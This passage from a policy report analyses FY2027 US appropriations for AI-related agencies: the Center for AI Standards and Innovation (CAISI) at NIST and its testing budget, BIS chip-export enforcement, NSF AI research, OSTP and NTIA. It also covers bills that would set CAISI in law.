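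About $11 million of the increase would pay for rapid tests of what American and foreign models can do, where they are vulnerable and what threats they pose to national security. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, with the aim of "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". Frontier AI means the most advanced models. NIST did not explain how it would test for American values, which is a much less clear goal than measuring whether a model can find a software flaw.

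The center planned to create 34 positions, including AI researchers, evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cybersecurity. Most of the technical jobs would pay about $144,000 or $169,000, far less than the leading AI companies offer. Salaries would use only $3.7 million of the increase in the first year, partly because NIST assumed the jobs would be vacant for a quarter of the year. The rest would cover expenses such as benefits, research contracts and equipment.

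NIST also set a target that Congress could check. With the $16 million increase, it planned to publish eight rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027, ten in 2028 and twelve a year from 2029. Without the increase, it would publish four in 2027 and five a year by 2029. A count of public reports would exclude any evaluations that CAISI shares only with companies or other agencies, so it may understate what the $16 million would buy. The count also doesn't measure how thorough each test is, so NIST could meet the target with shallow tests.

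Lutnick's department and the White House shared responsibility for this request. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, was the only witness scheduled for the House Science Committee's July 2026 hearing on the science budget. His office helped write the AI Action Plan, the administration's 2025 AI strategy, which NIST cited as the reason for expanding CAISI. Lutnick's announcement and the request suggest that the two officials object to AI regulation and to the language of safety but want the government to be able to test advanced models.

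The request also changed how NIST presents its research budget. According to the House Science Committee, the request divided the research account into seven new programs, including one for critical and emerging technologies that lists AI separately. If Congress adopted this structure, appropriators could more easily see when NIST moved money into or out of AI, but CAISI would still not have its own budget line.

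### What appropriators offered for FY2027

Rogers's subcommittee gave the center part of what it requested. The House Appropriations Committee (2026) raised CAISI's ceiling to $15 million in the draft report it posted for the May 2026 markup, 50 percent above the FY2026 ceiling but $12 million below the request.

The committee also gave CAISI more to do with the money. NIST would have to use some of the $15 million for grants to develop secure AI chips and ways to verify a chip's location, which could help officials detect smuggling. The committee did not set an amount for the grants. If NIST spent $5 million on them, for example, the center would have $10 million left for its other work, the same as the FY2026 ceiling.

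The committee also gave NIST further instructions without attaching money to them. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, NIST would have to write a voluntary framework for securing AI systems throughout their use and publish guidance on the security risks of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. The committee also encouraged work on standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. It dropped the previous year's passages on alignment, pre-deployment testing and comparisons with Chinese models. It also dropped the funding minimum for AI research, although it kept one for quantum science. NIST could still do all of this work under its general powers, but with less direction from the House.

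The House's NIST total was $445.8 million higher than the administration's request, but earmarks and the Manufacturing Extension Partnership account for all of the difference. The laboratories would receive $3.8 million less than the President requested and $118.5 million less than in FY2026. Rogers's bill therefore supported a larger CAISI within a research agency that would shrink by 14 percent.

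Rogers and his Republican colleagues described the bill in much the same terms as earlier ones. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*, the majority's summary, says the bill "right-sizes federal agencies" and invests in efforts to counter China. CAISI fits the second aim, which may be why its ceiling rose while NIST's other research lost money. The committee's Democrats, whose senior member on the subcommittee is Grace Meng, highlighted the $119 million cut to NIST's research in their own summary, so their concern was with the laboratories as a whole, on which the center depends for colleagues and shared facilities.

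The full committee approved the bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May, according to the American Educational Research Association's notice *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting NSF* (2026). Rogers reported it to the House two days later.

The April letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation had reached Rogers and Meng about three weeks before that vote. Its 26 signers included Carnegie Mellon University, the software company Workday, Public Knowledge and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. They asked Congress to increase funding for NIST and CAISI, mainly to help the United States stay ahead in AI and carry out the administration's AI Action Plan. They named no figure, whereas the signers of the 2025 letter had requested $47.7 million. This made it easier for a broad group to agree, but it also let appropriators raise the ceiling by any amount and say they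 had responded. The administration was also asking for an increase, so the higher House ceiling is weak evidence that the letter worked.

The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) moved much later, releasing five draft bills on 12 November, six weeks after the fiscal year began. Its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends $81.1 billion for the CJS bill, about $3.7 billion more than the House, and lists AI among the strategic fields the committee wanted to support at NIST and other science agencies.

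A larger total gives negotiators more room, but the Senate had already committed some of it to the Census Bureau. The draft bill from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) included $454 million more for the bureau than the House bill did, to help it prepare for the 2030 census.

In early December 2026, NIST was operating under a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December. Agencies usually cannot start new programs under a continuing resolution, so the chip grants and most of CAISI's planned expansion would probably have to wait for a full-year bill. If Congress instead extended the resolution through September 2027, as it did in 2025, the center could again spend months without a clear funding figure.

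### Attempts to put the center into law

Members of both parties have tried since 2024 to give the office a basis in law. That year the Senate Commerce Committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act and the House Science Committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act. Both bills would have established an AI testing center at NIST, but neither received a floor vote.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led a new attempt in 2026. His bill, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would amend the 2020 law that ordered NIST's AI risk framework. It would rename CAISI again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year from FY2027 through FY2032, according to Roll Call (2026). The committee approved it 29 to 0 in June.

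Some members wanted a much larger authorization. One offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, and the committee postponed a decision on the funding level. Roll Call reported that the committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, acknowledged the question in his opening remarks and spoke in favor of an increase.

Neither authorization would have funded CAISI, whose budget would still depend on the appropriators. Obernolte's figure of $20 million could even make it harder to provide the $27 million the administration had already requested, because appropriators often treat an authorized amount as a maximum. An authorization of $100 million would have removed that problem, but the subcommittee would still have had to find the money within a research account it was trying to reduce.

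Authorization would help CAISI in other ways. A commerce secretary could now close the center after notifying the appropriations committees. If Congress established it by statute, closing it would require another law, at least formally. The statute would also address House appropriators' apparent doubts about the center's legal basis. A permanent legal mandate might also make it easier to recruit people who could earn more elsewhere.

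Other members have put the center into broader bills. A bill published by the office of Rep. Lieu, a California Democrat, would establish CAISI under its current name, alongside programs for AI research and education. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft from June, included a section on governing frontier AI. Lori Trahan is a Massachusetts Democrat, so the draft had sponsors from both parties.

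By December, some members wanted the Commerce Department to regulate frontier AI as well as test it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, describes three proposals: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the department with the power to block dangerous models, which CAISI has never had. None had become law. A regulator would need lawyers, investigators and technical staff. Its budget would have to come through the CJS bill unless Congress gave it another source of money, such as fees from AI companies.

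## Chip export controls, AI research and policy offices in the same bill

CAISI accounts for very little of the AI-related spending in the CJS bill. The subcommittee also funds export controls on AI chips, university research on AI, and two offices that advise the President on technology. The table shows total funding for the four agencies involved, because Congress gives none of them a separate account for AI. The figures come from the Congressional Research Service, the House Appropriations Committee's summary of its FY2027 bill, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

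| Millions of dollars | FY2025 law | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill | FY2027 Senate bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bureau of Industry and Security | 191.0 | 235.0 | 450.0 | 450.0 | 414.2 |
| National Science Foundation | 9,060.0 | 8,750.0 | 3,963.2 | 7,000.0 | 8,800 |
| Office of Science and Technology Policy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | – |
| National Telecommunications and Information Administration | 59.0 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 47.0 | 51.0 |

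The telecommunications figures exclude about $550 million a year that Congress provided in the 2021 infrastructure law. The Senate summary does not list the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

### Export controls on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that enforces export controls, including those on advanced AI chips. GAO, Congress's audit agency, explains how the system works in *Export Controls* (2025). A company that wants to export a controlled product applies to BIS for a license. BIS staff review the application with the Defense, Energy and State Departments, and each agency makes its own recommendation. Officials can check a foreign buyer before deciding and again after the goods arrive. BIS special agents investigate suspected violations.

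The budget therefore pays for licensing officers and engineers to judge applications, agents to build cases, officials posted abroad to visit buyers, and data systems that connect them.

BIS received $191.0 million a year from FY2023 to FY2025. For FY2026 the administration asked for $303 million. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that this would be the largest investment in the bureau's history and would help pay for nearly 200 enforcement agents, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). The House committee proposed the full amount and the Senate committee $211 million. The final law provided $235 million, $44 million more than in FY2025.

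The committees also gave BIS different instructions that year. The House Appropriations Committee's *House Report 119-272* directed BIS to rescind all licenses to sell to Huawei or the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and included $2 million for export control officers in Taiwan and Finland. But it also urged caution about new limits on selling American technology to allies, because Chinese alternatives were improving. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Report 119-44* asked for a plan to pay whistleblowers who expose illegal exports of products such as AI chips. Tips could be a cheap way to find smugglers, though BIS would still need people to investigate the tips.

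For FY2027 the administration asked for $450 million, and most of the increase would go to enforcement. Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), that the enforcement unit would grow from $122 million to $301 million and from 299 positions to 669. The number of enforcement officials stationed overseas would rise from 25 to 65. The unit would gain 290 agents and 23 support specialists, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Another 57 people would generate leads and prosecute cases, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*.

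Kessler requested much less for licensing, $11.7 million for 38 engineers and technical experts who would also support enforcement cases. Another $20 million would pay for investigations that can lead to tariffs, which are separate from export controls.

The House committee again matched the request. This time the Senate committee came close, at $414.2 million, so a compromise between the two figures would raise BIS's budget by at least 76 percent. But until Congress passes a full-year law, BIS will probably have to postpone most of the hiring.

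### Whether more money would stop chip smuggling

Supporters of the increase argue that BIS has too few people to catch smugglers. In an April letter to appropriators, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited Justice Department cases that revealed that billions of dollars' worth of advanced AI chips had been smuggled into China, often through shell companies and intermediaries. Kessler said his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. His examples included an indictment of three people over a multibillion-dollar scheme to divert servers through Southeast Asia.

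These cases are good evidence that smuggling is a serious problem, but weaker evidence that a small budget caused it, because they don't show how many shipments a larger staff would have stopped. The staffing figures support that claim better. GAO counted 247 enforcement positions in FY2024, up from 171 in FY2013, but BIS had also taken on extensive new controls on Russia and China.

BIS's overall budget roughly doubled over that period, so Export Compliance Manager (2025), a trade magazine, was wrong to report that it had not risen in nearly a decade. But 104 of the 182 new positions went to an office that protects U.S. technology supply chains from foreign adversaries, for example by keeping Chinese software out of cars, and the division that handles licensing gained one position in 11 years.

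GAO also found problems that a larger budget would not necessarily solve. About 9 percent of BIS's funded positions were vacant at the end of FY2024. The bureau had not done bureau-wide workforce planning since 2016, so it had no long-term estimate of how many people it needed. Kessler's statement that the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger" does not replace such an estimate. The unit gained 76 positions between FY2013 and FY2024, and the FY2027 request would add 370 in a single year.

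Information sharing was another weakness. BIS kept records relevant to license applications in several classified and unclassified systems, and reviewers in other departments could not easily see all of them. Some reviewers told GAO that BIS had removed agreed license conditions without consulting them. BIS said it had removed only conditions that were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms. Commerce accepted GAO's recommendations on planning and information sharing.

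Agents can also enforce only the rules the administration sets. At the July hearing, Kessler said very few of Nvidia's H200 chips had shipped to China under approved licenses, according to Legis1, a congressional news site. BIS had approved about $10 billion worth of those licenses. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, pressed him about guidance from May that appeared to let Chinese companies keep the more advanced Blackwell chips they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. If buyers can keep smuggled chips, catching the sellers will do less to limit China's computing power.

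Commerce Secretary Lutnick told the House subcommittee on 23 April that the new agents would bring in more in fines than they cost. BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, which seems to support him. But the three settlements Kessler highlighted, worth $252 million, $95 million and $36 million, were with established companies that sold chipmaking equipment, design software, and automotive software and electronics. Collecting from a shell company that smuggles AI chips may be much harder. Fines also normally go to the Treasury, so the subcommittee would still have to fit the agents' salaries into its bill.

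An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee would order a study of chip security features that could detect smuggling, including their cost. The House's FY2027 instructions would have CAISI, rather than BIS, pay for chip-location research.

If export controls covered the remote use of chips, BIS would have to find out who was renting the chips as well as where they were. The FY2027 request would add only 38 technical experts to the bureau's licensing side.

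### AI research at the National Science Foundation

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is a major source of federal money for university research outside medicine. It spends about $700 million a year on AI researchers and research infrastructure, according to the Association of American Universities' *NSF Brief* (2026). That is about 70 times CAISI's FY2026 ceiling, but much of the work has little to do with testing AI for dangerous capabilities. For example, NSF announced $100 million with Capital One and Intel for a central hub and five AI research institutes in fields such as mental health, materials discovery and drug development.

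NSF also runs the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot program that gives researchers computing power and data. Few universities can afford the computers that leading AI companies use, so many academics would struggle to study large models independently without such a program. The Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot in FY2026, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* reports the same amount in the final agreement. This was three times the maximum for CAISI but about 0.3 percent of NSF's budget.

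Some members want to make NAIRR permanent. Rep. Lieu's bill to establish CAISI in law also has separate sections on NAIRR and its pilot. The Obernolte and Trahan discussion draft, which Rep. Obernolte's office published as *The Great American AI Act*, includes a section on NAIRR too. As with CAISI, authorization alone would not provide money.

NSF's wider budget is much less secure. The administration requested about $4.0 billion for FY2027, a cut of nearly 55 percent. The House committee proposed $7.0 billion, a cut of 20 percent, while the Senate committee proposed a small increase, to $8.8 billion.

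The House bill would cut NSF's combined funding for research and education by about 21 percent. It would end the separate science education account, which received $938.3 million in FY2026, and move its programs into the main research account. That account would fall by 10.3 percent, from $7,176.5 million to $6,440.1 million, even though it would also have to cover the education programs.

The House report directs NSF to prioritize research that serves national security, including AI and quantum computing, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026). If NSF kept its $700 million for AI intact under the House total, it would have to cut everything else by about 22 percent.

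The House report also "encourages" NSF to support research on AI's implications for society, which is weaker than directing it to set priorities. NSF might struggle to follow this instruction because the administration proposed to close the directorate that funds social, behavioral and economic research. The House bill neither supports nor rejects the closure. COSSA is campaigning to save the directorate, so it has a stake in the outcome. Still, economists and sociologists would presumably do much of the research the committee wants, and they would naturally look to the directorate for grants.

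### Two small policy offices

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) runs few programs and has an annual budget of about $8 million, less than CAISI's funding ceiling in FY2026. Its director, Michael Kratsios, advises the President, manages the council that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, and co-chairs the President's panel of outside science advisers.

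OSTP can influence much larger budgets through this work. NIST cited the AI Action Plan, which OSTP helped write, when it asked for more money for CAISI. In FY2026, House appropriators told BIS to control every technology on a 2024 list from the science council that OSTP's director manages. They have also told NSF to pause new rules on public access to research until OSTP has had time to repeal a 2022 memo. For an office like OSTP, access to the President probably matters more than a few million dollars. The House kept OSTP's budget flat for FY2027.

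The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) advises the President on communications and information policy. It published two reports on AI in 2024, during the Biden administration. In the first, on AI accountability, NTIA recommended independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems. The second covered open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. NTIA advised the government to monitor their risks and prepare to act rather than restrict them immediately.

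NTIA has no separate appropriation for AI work. Of its $51.0 million in FY2026, $50.0 million was for salaries and expenses, so its leaders decide how many people work on AI. The administration asked to cut the total to $47 million. The House matched that request, but the Senate committee kept the total at $51 million to help NTIA distribute broadband grants. Broadband also dominated the discussion of NTIA at Lutnick's April hearing, where Rogers asked about $700 million in unspent grant money for Kentucky.

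### How the House treated CAISI and the other agencies

In its FY2027 bill, the House committee met the administration's requests for BIS and NTIA, kept OSTP's funding flat, and gave NSF $3.0 billion more than the President requested. But it proposed a ceiling of $15 million for CAISI, little more than half the $27 million the administration sought. The bill would raise CAISI's ceiling by $5 million and BIS's funding by $215 million. BIS's increase is also more certain, because BIS has its own account, while CAISI's figure is only a maximum.

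The majority's summary says the BIS money would "fully support President Trump's export control strategy" and protect American technology. It also says the bill invests in AI and other emerging technologies. This second claim is hard to reconcile with the cuts to NSF and NIST's laboratories, which do AI research. In the House Appropriations Committee's press release, *Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2026), Rogers emphasized fraud enforcement, space exploration and national security. Most of the bill's cuts were to science, research and economic programs, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Appropriators Approve $77 Billion CJS Spending Bill* (2026).

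Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee called the science cuts an attack on American competitiveness, but their summary lists the BIS increase without criticism. In the Senate, Jerry Moran and Chris Van Hollen, the senior Republican and Democrat on the CJS subcommittee, both backed a larger BIS budget in 2025, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase* (2025).

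Neither party's House summary mentions CAISI or explains why BIS received its full request and CAISI did not. One likely reason is that CAISI shares an account with NIST's other laboratories, so giving it another $12 million without raising the account's total would have meant deeper cuts to research on subjects such as quantum science or cybersecurity. But the subcommittee set that total, and $12 million was less than 6 percent of the increase it gave BIS.
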